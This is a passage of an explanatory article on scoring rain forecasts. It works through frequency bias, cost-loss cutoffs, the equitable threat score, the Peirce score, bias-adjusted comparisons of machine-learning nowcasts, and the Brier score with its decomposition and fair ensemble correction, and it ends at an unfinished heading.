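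Against independent ground radar observations, the published results imply frequency biases at 0.2 mm in an hour of about 1.0 in the United States, 0.9 in Europe and 0.8 in Japan. At 25 mm, the biases were about 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1. The cutoffs worked well for light rain, but the forecast had far too few hours of extreme rain in Europe. Some of the difference may come from the observations, because the space and ground radars do not measure the same thing.

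Probability cutoffs that are lower for larger amounts can produce contradictory forecasts. With a 28% chance of at least 7 mm and a 23% chance of at least 15 mm, *PARDIG*'s cutoffs give "no" for 7 mm and "yes" for 15 mm. *PARDIG* resolves this by using the highest amount whose probability reaches the cutoff for that amount.

### When misses and false alarms cost different amounts

Matching the observed frequency is useful for a map that should look realistic, but it is seldom the best rule for a decision. Suppose that rain costs an unprotected user a loss $L$, and that protection costs $C$ and prevents the whole loss. If the probability of rain is $p$, protection costs $C$ for certain and going without costs $pL$ on average. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

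$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

so the best cutoff is the ratio of the cost to the loss. The table applies this to the 10,000 invented cases, with a loss of 100 euros per unprotected event and protection at either 5 or 50 euros.

| Cutoff | Frequency bias | Total cost with protection at €5 | Total cost with protection at €50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.0 | €16,000 | €83,500 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | €20,000 | €51,500 |
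| 0.60 | 0.70 | €28,750 | €44,500 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | €38,750 | €45,500 |
| Never protect | 0 | €50,000 | €50,000 |

When protection is cheap, the best of these choices predicts rain three times as often as it occurs, but when protection is expensive, the best choice predicts rain less often than it occurs. *Forecast verification* gives fog at airports as a case where deliberate overforecasting may be justified because a missed event is so costly.

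The rule relies on calibrated probabilities. If we halved them all, the highest would be 0.45, and a user with a cutoff of 0.5 would never protect. That would cost the user €50,000 instead of €44,500. The rule also assumes that users know their costs and that protection is fully effective, which is often untrue.

A weather service cannot choose one cutoff that suits everybody, because the consequences of a wrong forecast differ between users. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) describes a hypothetical city that cancels its New Year fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology uses much lower cutoffs in its outlooks for emergency services, where thunderstorms are "possible" from 10% and "likely" from 30%.

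Adjusting the probabilities to get the desired "yes" is a worse solution. Loveday and colleagues describe how forecasters in the Australian tropics raised the thunderstorm probability to at least 30% in summer whenever the daily chance of rain exceeded 34%. This made a thunderstorm icon appear in the public forecast. A separate rule for the icon would have had the same effect without altering a number that other users might rely on.

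### What a bias of 1 can hide

Errors in opposite directions cancel when we pool the counts. If 250 events occur on the coast and 250 in the mountains, and a system issues 400 "yes" forecasts for the coast and 100 for the mountains, its overall bias is 1, even though the regional biases are 1.6 and 0.4.

Errors can also cancel between hours. Over the Great Plains of the United States, *PARDIG* shows that ERA5 misses the build-up of rain early in the night and produces too much during the day. Those results are for average amounts, not yes/no events, but the same pattern in event counts would cancel out in a daily total. Calculating the bias separately for each region, season and time of day would reveal such errors, if each group contains enough events.

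Frequency bias also doesn't depend on whether the "yes" forecasts coincide with the rain. Scattering 500 of them at random over the 10,000 invented cases would give a perfect bias of 1. HRES had a bias close to 1 over the United States at a threshold of 1 mm, but it predicted only 47% of the observed events, and only 45% of its "yes" forecasts were correct.

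## How well yes/no forecasts match the rain (equitable threat score)

Of 500 "yes" forecasts scattered at random over the 10,000 invented cases, only about 25 would coincide with rain. The threat score, also known as the critical success index, measures how far the "yes" forecasts and the events overlap:

$$\text{threat score}=\frac{a}{a+b+c}$$

The threat score runs from 0 for no hits to 1 for no errors. Correct negatives (d) do not enter the formula, so correct forecasts of easy dry hours cannot raise the score. The random forecasts would have 25 hits, 475 false alarms and 475 misses, which gives a score of 0.026. At a cutoff of 0.30, the invented forecasts score 335/865, or 0.387.

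The equitable threat score (ETS) deducts the hits that chance alone would produce, written r:

$$\text{ETS}=\frac{a-r}{a+b+c-r},\qquad r=\frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of cases. If the "yes" forecasts were unrelated to the weather, rain would follow 5% of them, the same share as for all forecasts. At a cutoff of 0.30 there are 700 "yes" forecasts, so r is 35 and ETS is 300/830, or 0.361. A perfect forecast has an ETS of 1, and the lowest possible value is −1/3. NCEP regards a forecast with an ETS of zero or less as useless.

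| Cutoff | Frequency bias | Hits | Hits expected by chance | Threat score | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 415 | 75 | 0.262 | 0.225 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 335 | 35 | 0.387 | 0.361 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 230 | 17.5 | 0.371 | 0.353 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 120 | 7.5 | 0.226 | 0.215 |

The deduction lowers the score by less than 0.04 at every cutoff, because random forecasts rarely hit a rare event. It lowers the score much more for common events. If rain fell in a third of all hours and a forecaster said "yes" at random equally often, the threat score would be 0.20 even though the forecasts had no skill.

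### A correction from 1884

Both scores came out of a dispute about tornado forecasts, which Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", and 96.6% were right. Two months after he published the results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert proposed a "ratio of verification", now called the threat score, and a "ratio of success", now called ETS. With 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses, Finley's forecasts had a threat score of 0.228 and an ETS of 0.216.

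Gilbert also recalculated the scores with "no tornado" as the event. The ratio of verification rose to 0.966, while the ratio of success stayed at 0.216. ETS is therefore the same whether the event is a wet hour or a dry one. In the invented data at a cutoff of 0.30, the threat score is 0.387 for rain and 0.945 for no rain, but ETS is 0.361 for both.

Meteorologists later rediscovered the uncorrected ratio and gave it its two modern names. The US National Weather Service used it to grade severe weather warnings. Schaefer objected in 1990 that this penalised forecasters who work where severe storms are rare, and instead revived Gilbert's corrected version and called it the Gilbert skill score.

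The correction only partly meets that objection. Suppose the invented forecasts still caught 67% of events and gave a false "yes" in 3.8% of the other hours, but the base rate were 20% instead of 5%. ETS would rise from 0.361 to 0.51, although the forecasts would be no better at telling wet hours from dry ones. Göber, Wilson and colleagues (2004), in *Fairplay in the verification of operational quantitative precipitation forecasts*, object to ETS for this reason, and add that neither the score nor the difference between two scores has an obvious meaning as a probability.

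The base rate can greatly distort a comparison between rainfall thresholds. One study checked eight years of six-hourly forecasts from a British model against 42 rain gauges. A forecast of at least 0.1 mm raised the odds of that much rain from about 1:3 to 2:1, a factor of six. A forecast of at least 10 mm raised the odds from 1:125 to 2:5, a factor of 50. The heavy-rain forecasts were wrong more often but more informative. A lower ETS at 5 mm than at 0.25 mm is therefore weak evidence that a system forecasts heavy rain badly. A related problem is that ETS can misstate skill when it is calculated from pooled data for places with different climates (Hamill and Juras, 2006).

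### The cutoff with the highest ETS

With calibrated probabilities, we can work out which cutoff gives the best ETS. Take a case with probability p that currently counts as "no" and change it to "yes". On average, this adds p hits and 1 − p false alarms, removes p misses, and adds s, the base rate, to the hits expected by chance. The numerator of ETS grows by p − s and the denominator by 1 − p − s. If ETS currently equals E, the change raises it when p − s is greater than E(1 − p − s), or

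$$p>\frac{s+E(1-s)}{1+E}$$

At the best cutoff, no further change raises the ETS, so E is the highest ETS the forecasts can reach. In the invented data, this E is 0.361, which gives a cutoff of 0.289. The forecasts of 0.30 therefore fall just on the "yes" side, as in the table. Without the chance correction, the same argument gives a cutoff of 0.279 for the threat score.

This cutoff is below one half whenever the base rate is below one half and the forecasts are imperfect. It also falls as the forecasts get worse. With a best ETS of 0.10 and the same base rate, it would be 0.13, and with no skill it would equal the base rate. Maximising ETS at every lead time would therefore require lower cutoffs for later hours, even if the probabilities were well calibrated throughout.

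Lowering the cutoff can raise ETS even when it causes overforecasting. If we counted a random 150 of the 350 forecasts of 0.30 as "yes", the frequency bias would be exactly 1 and ETS would be 0.357. Counting all 350 raises the bias to 1.4 and ETS to 0.361. The increase in ETS is tiny here, but this insensitivity is also a problem. Lowering the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.30 doubles the number of "yes" forecasts but changes ETS by less than 0.01, so a user could not tell from ETS that the two sets of forecasts would lead to very different decisions.

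ETS rewards overforecasting more when the forecast puts the rain in the wrong place. In *Examining the Sensitivity of Various Performance Measures*, Baldwin and Kain represent an observed rain area and its forecast by two overlapping circles, then vary the distance between them and the size of the forecast circle. If the circles start at equal size with their centres one radius apart, and the base rate is 5%, doubling the area of the forecast circle raises ETS from 0.22 to 0.26, because the larger circle covers more of the rain. The frequency bias that gives the highest ETS increases as the forecast moves further from the observed rain. With a base rate of 33%, the same doubling lowers ETS from 0.05 to 0.01, and Baldwin and Kain find that the best bias is close to 1. The 5% case is more relevant to hourly rain.

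### The ceiling set by frequency bias

Frequency bias also limits how high ETS can go. If the bias B is below 1, the best possible outcome is that every "yes" forecast is a hit. The number of hits is then B times the number of events, there are no false alarms, and the highest possible ETS is

$$\frac{B(1-s)}{1-sB}$$

If B is above 1, the forecast can at best catch every event, and the ceiling is the reciprocal of this fraction. For a rare event, the ceiling is close to B when B is below 1 and close to 1/B when B is above 1.

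At a cutoff of 0.90, where the bias is 0.30, the invented forecasts have an ETS of 0.215 out of a possible 0.289. At a cutoff of 0.60, they score 0.353 out of a possible 0.689. The ETS is lower at 0.90 but much closer to its maximum, because 80% of the yes forecasts were right. Much of the low score at 0.90 is due to the small number of yes forecasts.

In real models, frequency bias can severely limit the highest possible ETS. HRES had a frequency bias of about 0.2 over Europe for at least 7 mm in an hour, so its ETS would have been only about 0.2 even if it had put every hour of such rain in exactly the right place. A developer who saw only the ETS might work on the location of the rain, when the more urgent fault was that the model forecast such heavy rain too rarely.

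### Why ETS is not strictly equitable

Gandin and Murphy introduced the term "equitable" in 1992 for scores that meet two requirements. First, all random forecasts and all constant forecasts must have the same expected score. Second, the score must be a weighted sum of the four counts in the contingency table, with weights that depend only on the base rate. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) show in *Equitability revisited* that ETS meets neither requirement, despite its name.

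ETS fails the first requirement because it is a ratio. Suppose that exactly one of two days will be wet, and a forecaster says "yes" for one of them at random. The expected number of hits by chance, r, is 0.5. A lucky guess has an ETS of 1 and an unlucky one −1/3, so the average is 1/3 instead of 0. An extra hit raises the numerator and also lowers the denominator, by removing both a miss and a false alarm, so good luck raises ETS more than bad luck lowers it. With four days, two of them wet, and two random "yes" forecasts, the average falls to 1/9.

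According to Hogan and colleagues, the expected ETS of random forecasts is always positive but drops below 0.01 with more than about 30 cases. This effect is negligible for 10,000 point-hours but could matter for small subsets. ECMWF, for example, computes ETS for each station over a period and then averages the stations. Averaging would not remove an error that has the same sign at every station, so each station needs a long enough record.

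Some alternatives need far larger samples to be equitable. One is the symmetric extreme dependency score, which was designed to stay informative for rare events. With a base rate of 2% and 1,000 cases, random forecasts with the right frequency have an expected score of about −0.5, and bringing that score within 0.01 of zero takes more than 25,000 cases.

Researchers disagree about the second requirement. Hogan and colleagues would drop it because a score can treat all random forecasts alike without being a weighted sum. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2010), in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction*, would keep it because it makes it easier to trace why two systems score differently. With fixed weights, each hit or false alarm contributes a known amount, so one can find the days and places responsible for the difference. In ETS, the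 effect of one more hit depends on all the other cases.

### An equitable score with a different bias

Under the strict definition, only one score for yes/no events qualifies, apart from rescaled versions of it. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed it in 1884, a few months after Finley's paper. It is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{Peirce score}=\frac{a}{a+c}-\frac{b}{b+d}$$

The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free hours that had a "yes" forecast. It is easy to confuse with the share of "yes" forecasts that were wrong. At a cutoff of 0.30, the false-alarm rate is 3.8%, but 52% of "yes" forecasts were wrong. In the two-day example, a lucky guess has a Peirce score of 1 and an unlucky one has −1, so random guessing averages exactly zero.

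Although the score is equitable, it can still favour a biased forecast. In the invented data, it is highest at a cutoff of 0.10, where there are three times as many "yes" forecasts as events. The last column of the table gives the saving, compared with never protecting, for the user in the earlier example, who loses €100 in each unprotected event and can buy protection for €5.

| Cutoff | Frequency bias | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Peirce score | Saving with protection at €5 |
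|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.830 | 0.114 | 0.716 | €34,000 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.670 | 0.038 | 0.632 | €30,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.460 | 0.013 | 0.447 | €21,250 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.003 | 0.237 | €11,250 |

With 500 events and 9,500 non-events, each hit adds 1/500 to the score and each false alarm subtracts 1/9,500. Lowering the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.10 produces 80 more hits, which raise the score by 0.160, and 720 more false alarms, which lower it by 0.076. Forecasting "yes" raises the score on average whenever the probability of rain is above 5%, the base rate, because each hit then comes with fewer than 19 false alarms.

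Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, show that equitability requires this ratio of penalties. Always forecasting "no" produces a miss in 5% of cases, and always forecasting "yes" produces a false alarm in the other 95%. The two strategies have the same expected penalty only if a miss is penalised 19 times as heavily as a false alarm. With penalties of 0.95 for a miss and 0.05 for a false alarm, both strategies average 0.0475.

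That ratio suits a user whose cost of protection divided by the loss equals the base rate, as it does for the €5 user. That user's savings in the table equal the Peirce score multiplied by €47,500, the saving from a perfect forecast. For the user whose protection costs €50, the best cutoff was 0.60, where the Peirce score is far below its maximum. Baldwin and Kain found something similar with their circles. When protection cost half of the loss, the most valuable forecasts had a bias below 1, but none of the accuracy scores they tested indicated this.

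### Wet forecasts for dry places

The best forecast under an equitable score depends on the local base rate, so it can differ between places with the same weather outlook. Taggart and Loveday illustrate this with a rain system that crosses nine places. Each has a forecast 65% chance of some rain, 23% chance of more than 5 mm and 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The places differ only in their usual chance of rain, which ranges from 10% to 90%. Under a family of equitable scores that includes the Peirce score, the best single forecast ranges from 11.6 mm at the driest place to 0 mm at the wettest, while the median forecast is 2.5 mm at all nine.

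The same thing happens with SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), which Rodwell and colleagues developed to monitor ECMWF's forecasts of 24-hour rain and which developers of machine-learning weather models now also use. SEEPS sorts each day into dry (up to 0.2 mm), light or heavy, and sets the boundary between light and heavy so that light days are twice as common as heavy ones in the local climate. The score is the average of two error scores, one for each boundary between categories, and each is a version of the Peirce score. In the example with nine places, the best forecast under SEEPS is "heavy" where the usual chance of rain is 40% or less, and "dry" where it is 70% or more.

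Rodwell and colleagues argued that SEEPS discourages hedging, and tested this by relabelling some forecasts after the event. They found that moving forecasts to a neighbouring category improves the score only if the original category verified less often than its climatological frequency. Taggart and Loveday accept that result but note that it concerns changes to an existing set of forecasts. A developer who tunes a model to SEEPS from the start would still have a reason to make it forecast rain too often in dry climates and too rarely in wet ones.

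The other disputed claim is that equitable scores push the distribution of forecasts towards that of the observations. Taggart and Loveday tested this with an idealised quantity that follows a bell curve and forecasters who know the correct probabilities. By their formulas, when the predictable part of the weather varies half as much as the unpredictable part, the best single forecasts under the equitable scores have about 4.2 times the standard deviation of the observations. The ratio falls to 1.6 when the predictable part varies twice as much as the unpredictable part. Forecasts of the mean vary too little, at 0.45 and 0.89 times the observed standard deviation, but their distribution is closer to that of the observations in both cases. These results refute the general claim, although the exact figures would not carry over to rain, which is far from a bell curve.

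Taggart and Loveday recommend first deciding how a forecaster should turn probabilities into a "yes" or "no", then choosing a score that rewards following that rule. If the forecaster should say "yes" whenever the chance is above 30%, whatever the climate, the score can penalise each miss by 0.7 and each false alarm by 0.3. Such a score is not equitable, and a constant "no" would do well on it in a desert. That seems acceptable, since a constant "no" is often the right forecast there.

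They also construct an equitable score for the probabilities themselves, under which forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting a probability they do not believe. Earlier work had proved that no smooth score can have both properties. Their score jumps at the base rate and is constant on either side of it, so it is of little use for judging whether the percentages are right. With a base rate of 5%, for example, forecasts of 6% and 99% receive the same penalty if the hour stays dry.

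### Comparing systems with different biases

Changing the score does not remove the influence of bias, but researchers can remove the difference in bias before scoring. *A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) does this in an audit of machine-learning forecasts of the next few radar images, using SEVIR, a widely used collection of storms. Researchers usually divide each image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, keep the highest value in each block, and count the block as an event if that value reaches a fixed intensity threshold. Only about one pixel in 1,238 reaches the highest threshold in common use. A model that smooths out the peaks can follow a storm closely and still miss most of those events.

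For each system, Munim and colleagues used half of the storms to fit a curve that adjusts the forecast intensities until their distribution matches the observed one. They then scored the adjusted forecasts on the other half. The curve never reverses the order of two pixels, so it cannot make a system better at ranking places by storm intensity. If a difference between two systems disappears after this adjustment, the original scores are not evidence that one of them ranked places better.

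The clearest case is EarthFormer and the first stage of a system called CasCast, which have the same architecture but were trained by separate groups. Before the adjustment, the CasCast stage had a threat score 29.5% lower than EarthFormer's, and afterwards it was 5.3% higher. The frequency biases explain the change, as they had been 0.28 for EarthFormer and 0.17 for the CasCast stage. A forecast with a bias of 0.17 cannot have a threat score above 0.17, so the CasCast stage's score of 0.147 was already close to the limit.

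Munim and colleagues then compared every pair among six systems at six intensities and with five ways of grouping pixels, making 450 comparisons. When they refitted the curve after grouping the pixels, using the values that enter the score, the sign of the difference reversed in 64 comparisons. In 46 of these, the 95% intervals excluded zero both before and after the refitting. The comparisons share the same systems and storms, so 64 out of 450 is not an estimate of how often published rankings are wrong. But the size of each shift had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in bias.

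Repeating one comparison with ETS tested whether the chance correction helps. CasCast's second stage adds sharp detail to the first, and at the highest intensity it raised the threat score by 109%. Adjusting both stages reduced this gain to 13%. With ETS, the same adjustment reduced the gain from 108% to 12.5%, so the chance correction made practically no difference, as expected for rare events, where r is small.

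Adjustment can also reveal a model's advantage. EarthFormer's lead over a forecast that repeats the last radar image grew from 8% to 31% after adjustment. The audit found a similar case in daily rain. For 50 mm in 24 hours, three days ahead, the machine-learning model FuXi had a frequency bias of 0.16 and a threat score 0.025 below that of HRES, but 0.082 above it after adjustment. This comparison used observations from ERA5, which has too little heavy rain, so the result may not hold against gauges or radar.

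The adjusted scores do not give the true ranking either, because predicting the right intensity is a real skill and users of the unadjusted forecasts will experience their bias. The result can also depend on how the curve is fitted. CasCast's second stage kept a 13% lead with a fit to individual pixels, but fell 6.5% behind with a fit after grouping. Munim and colleagues therefore offer the adjustment as a check on what a difference in scores means, to be reported alongside the original scores and the frequency bias.

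Probability forecasts allow a simpler version of the check, because each system can have its own cutoff, chosen on other days to give the same frequency bias. For example, halving all the invented probabilities lowers ETS at a cutoff of 0.5 from 0.353 to 0, but the difference disappears when the cutoffs are chosen to give equal frequency bias. Users who will apply the same cutoff to whichever forecast they receive still need a comparison at that cutoff.

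## How good the probabilities are (Brier score and Brier skill score)

Unlike frequency bias and ETS, the Brier score needs no cutoff. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $x_i$, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.30 costs 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.09 if it does not. For the invented data, the penalties add up as follows:

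| Forecast probability | Penalty per event | Penalty per non-event | Events | Non-events | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 85 | 8,415 | 84.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 80 | 720 | 72.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 105 | 245 | 73.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 110 | 90 | 50.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 120 | 30 | 25.50 |

The total is 305.15, and dividing it by 10,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0305.

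Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score because forecasters were "playing the system", choosing forecasts for their effect on the verification instead of saying what they expected. His paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which gives twice the modern value. The invented forecasts would score 0.061 by that definition. Scores from older papers may therefore need halving before they are compared with modern ones.

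### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ but states $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and the squared term is zero only when $p=q$. The forecaster therefore expects the best score from stating $q$, which makes the Brier score proper.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Jolliffe and Stephenson give the mean absolute difference as an example in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. A forecaster who believes the chance of precipitation is 30% expects an absolute error of 0.42 from stating 0.30 but only 0.30 from stating zero. On the invented data, the mean absolute error is 0.060 for the forecasts and 0.050 for a constant forecast of zero, so this score would rank the useless constant forecast higher.

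The term $q(1-q)$ is the penalty that remains when the forecaster has the chance exactly right. For a true chance of 10%, it is 0.09. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) therefore warns that a Brier score of zero does not show that a model is perfect and may indicate a serious error. In rain verification, one would first check whether the observations had leaked into the forecasts.

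### Skill relative to climatology

A low Brier score is weak evidence of skill when the event is rare. Forecasting a probability of zero for every hour in the invented data scores 0.050. If the base rate were 0.5%, the same forecast would score 0.005, about a sixth of the 0.0305 scored by forecasts that have skill.

The Brier skill score removes most of this effect by comparing the forecast with a reference:

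$$\mathrm{BSS}=1-\frac{\mathrm{BS}}{\mathrm{BS}_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

A forecaster who always states the base rate $s$ has a Brier score of $s(1-s)$, which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The invented forecasts therefore have a BSS of 1 − 0.0305/0.0475, or 0.358. A BSS of 1 would require certain and correct forecasts for every hour, and a BSS of 0 means no improvement on the reference. Real climatologies vary with place, season and hour, and the choice of reference climatology can change the BSS considerably.

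Jolliffe and Stephenson note that BSS remains proper if the climatology comes from other data, but not if it comes from the cases being scored, except in the limit of a very large sample. When the event is rare, a sample that happens to contain few events has a small reference score. BSS divides by that score, so errors in that sample count for more. This gives forecasters a slight incentive to state probabilities that are too low.

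Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to skill scores in general, partly because they measure progress towards perfect foresight, which uncertainty about the initial state of the atmosphere makes impossible. A BSS of 0.358 could be close to the best achievable at that lead time, or far from it. Wheatcroft also shows that such ratios are biased in small samples. If two systems predict an amount equally well, with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected skill of one relative to the other is −2/(N − 2) for N cases, which is −0.25 for ten cases and −0.002 for a thousand. The difference between two scores has no such bias, so it is worth reporting too, and here it is 0.0170.

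### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which help to explain why a forecast scored as it did. The identity that proved the score proper also gives a short derivation. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ forecasts of the same probability $p_k$, and let the event follow in a fraction $o_k$ of them. The mean penalty within the group is then $(p_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$. Over all cases, the average of $o_k$ is $s$, so the average of $o_k(1-o_k)$ equals $s(1-s)$ minus the average of $(o_k-s)^2$. This gives

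$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-s)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{s(1-s)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, the reliability term measures departure from calibration, so a smaller value is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the weather. For the invented forecasts, the three terms give 0.0002 − 0.0172 + 0.0475 = 0.0305, the same Brier score as before.

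| Forecast probability | Observed frequency | Share of cases | Reliability term | Resolution term | Share of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 85% | 0 | 0.0014 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 8% | 0 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.5% | 0 | 0.0022 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 2% | 0.00005 | 0.0050 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.5% | 0.00015 | 0.0084 | 49% |

The top two groups contain 3.5% of the cases but account for 78% of the resolution. A BSS based on 10,000 point-hours can therefore depend on very few weather events. If all 150 forecasts of 0.90 came from one storm, leaving it out would lower the BSS from 0.358 to 0.235.

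Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the reliability and resolution terms as differences between scores. In the invented data, recalibration replaces each forecast probability with the observed frequency that followed it, so 0.60 becomes 0.55 and 0.90 becomes 0.80. This lowers the Brier score from 0.0305 to 0.0303, and the difference is the reliability term. The resolution term is the difference between the recalibrated score and climatology's score of 0.0475. The same subtraction works for other scores. Recalibration would barely improve the score here, and only better information about where and when it will rain could improve it much. The reliability diagram shows the same quantities as distances on a graph.

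The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when every forecast in a group has the same probability. Postprocessed forecasts can take any value, so people usually sort them into bins. If one bin held both the 0.60 and the 0.90 forecasts, the three terms would sum to 0.0310 instead of 0.0305. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, correct this by adding the variance of the forecasts within each bin (0.0008 here) and subtracting twice their covariance with the outcomes (0.0013 here). In forecasts of Pacific sea temperature, leaving out these two terms inflated the total by up to 25% when there were few bins. Stephenson and colleagues count them as resolution, whereas Siegert's subtraction puts them into reliability, so published values of either term may not be comparable.

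### Why skill usually falls as the rain gets heavier

When forecasts are calibrated, the reliability term is zero and BSS equals the average probability forecast for hours with the event minus the average for hours without it. With the top two labels corrected to 0.55 and 0.80, these averages are 0.394 and 0.032, and the BSS is 0.362. A high BSS therefore requires high probabilities for a good share of the events. Heavy hourly rain is too hard to place to justify such probabilities. Even Hamill's well-calibrated system seldom gave more than a 50% chance of 5 mm.

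Suppose that 5 mm falls in 50 of 10,000 point-hours. A calibrated system gives a probability of 0.20 in 100 of those 10,000 point-hours, 20 of which have the event, and 0.003 in the rest. The high forecasts are 40 times the base rate and cover two fifths of the events, which could be very useful to someone responsible for a storm drain, yet the BSS is only 0.08. A lower BSS at a higher threshold means that the forecasts are further from certainty, but they may still contain useful information.

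The decline also depends on the reference forecast. Scheuerer scored postprocessed forecasts of six-hour rain in Germany against the raw ensemble instead of climatology. The BSS was 0.055 for any rain, 0.046 for 5 mm, 0.057 for 10 mm and 0.040 for 15 mm. It doesn't fall steadily because it measures the gain from postprocessing over the raw ensemble, which also has trouble with heavy rain.

### What a negative score means

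BSS is negative when the reliability term exceeds the resolution term. The forecast as issued then did worse than climatology, but it may still contain useful information.

The yes/no forecasts at a cutoff of 0.30 show how this happens. If a service issues each "yes" as 100% and each "no" as 0%, the squared error is 1 for every wrong forecast and 0 for every right one. There were 365 false alarms and 165 misses, so the Brier score is 0.0530 and the BSS is −0.12. Rain followed 48% of the "yes" forecasts and only 1.8% of the "no" forecasts. If the service issued those two percentages instead, the Brier score would be 0.0337 and the BSS 0.29. In practice the percentages would have to come from earlier cases, so the gain would probably be a little smaller.

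The sign also depends on which no-skill forecast is the reference. A forecaster who issued 100% at random in 5% of hours, and 0% in the rest, would have an expected Brier score of 0.095. Against that reference, the same yes/no forecasts have a skill of 0.44. Jolliffe and Stephenson favour the stricter test, in which a forecast has to beat the best score available without skill, which for the Brier score comes from a constant probability.

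### Small ensembles and the fair Brier score

An ensemble can score badly merely because it is small. Suppose that the true chance of rain is $q$ and each of $m$ members independently produces rain with the same chance. The share of wet members varies by luck, and this raises the expected Brier score from $q(1-q)$ to

$$q(1-q)\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

An ideal ten-member ensemble therefore has a Brier score 10% worse than the true probabilities would, and an ideal fifty-member ensemble has one 2% worse. If the recalibrated probabilities in the invented example were the true ones, a ten-member ensemble drawn from them would have an expected BSS of about 0.30 instead of 0.36. A single model run would have an expected BSS of about −0.28, even if the model had no faults.

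The plain score also favours ensembles that are too confident. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, considers an event with a true chance of 0.25. A single forecast drawn with that chance has an expected score of 0.375, while one that never predicts the event scores 0.25, which is better. With two members, the expected score is still best when neither member ever produces the event. With four members, it is best when each has a 0.17 chance of producing the event, and with eight, a 0.21 chance, which is still below the correct 0.25.

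This matters for hourly rain. The same algebra shows that an ensemble of $m$ members gets its best expected score by never producing rain whenever the true chance is at most $1/(2m)$, which is 5% for ten members. At a true chance of 5%, ten honest members have an expected score of 0.052, which is worse than the 0.050 for ten members that are always dry.

The fair Brier score removes the distortion by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance. If $p$ is the share of the $m$ members that produce the event,

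$$\mathrm{BS}_{\mathrm{fair}}=(p-x)^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{m-1}$$

With three wet members out of ten, the correction is 0.21/9, or 0.023. The score falls from 0.49 to 0.467 if it rains and from 0.09 to 0.067 if it does not. When the true chance of rain is 5%, an ensemble whose members are each wet with that probability now has an expected score of 0.0475. The ensemble that is always dry gets no correction, because its members always agree, so its expected score stays at 0.050, which is worse.

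The formula assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution. Ferro shows that if every pair of members has correlation $c$, the correction must be multiplied by $1+cm/(1-c)$, which roughly doubles it for ten members and a correlation of 0.1. Estimating $c$ from the ensemble under test would make the score unfair again. For some kinds of dependence, no useful fair score exists. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) raises the same concern about training, since a postprocessing method may break the independence that the fair score assumes.

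Researchers also disagree about what verification should measure. The fair score estimates how an infinitely large ensemble from the same system would perform, which helps developers compare ensembles with different numbers of members. Users, however, receive probabilities from the actual members, including the sampling noise. For that reason, *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather ensemble, rejects the fair-score correction and scores the finite ensemble as it is.

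The size effect may be large enough to matter in some comparisons. Delle Monache, Steinhoff and colleagues (2024), in *CW3E's West-WRF 200-member Ensemble*, compared 200 members with global ensembles of 31 and 51 for daily rain in the western United States. On the plain score, an ideal ensemble would do 0.5% worse than the true probabilities with 200 members, 3.2% worse with 31 and 2.0% worse with 51. For two seasonal rainfall forecasts that Ferro discusses, the correction lowered the scores by about 5% but seldom changed which forecast was better. Software may apply the correction to ensembles by default, as the Python package *scores* does according to its tutorial *Brier Score*, so it helps to check which version is being computed. The correction does not apply to probabilities that come directly from a formula, such as those from Hamill's neural network.

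### A model trained on satellite rain

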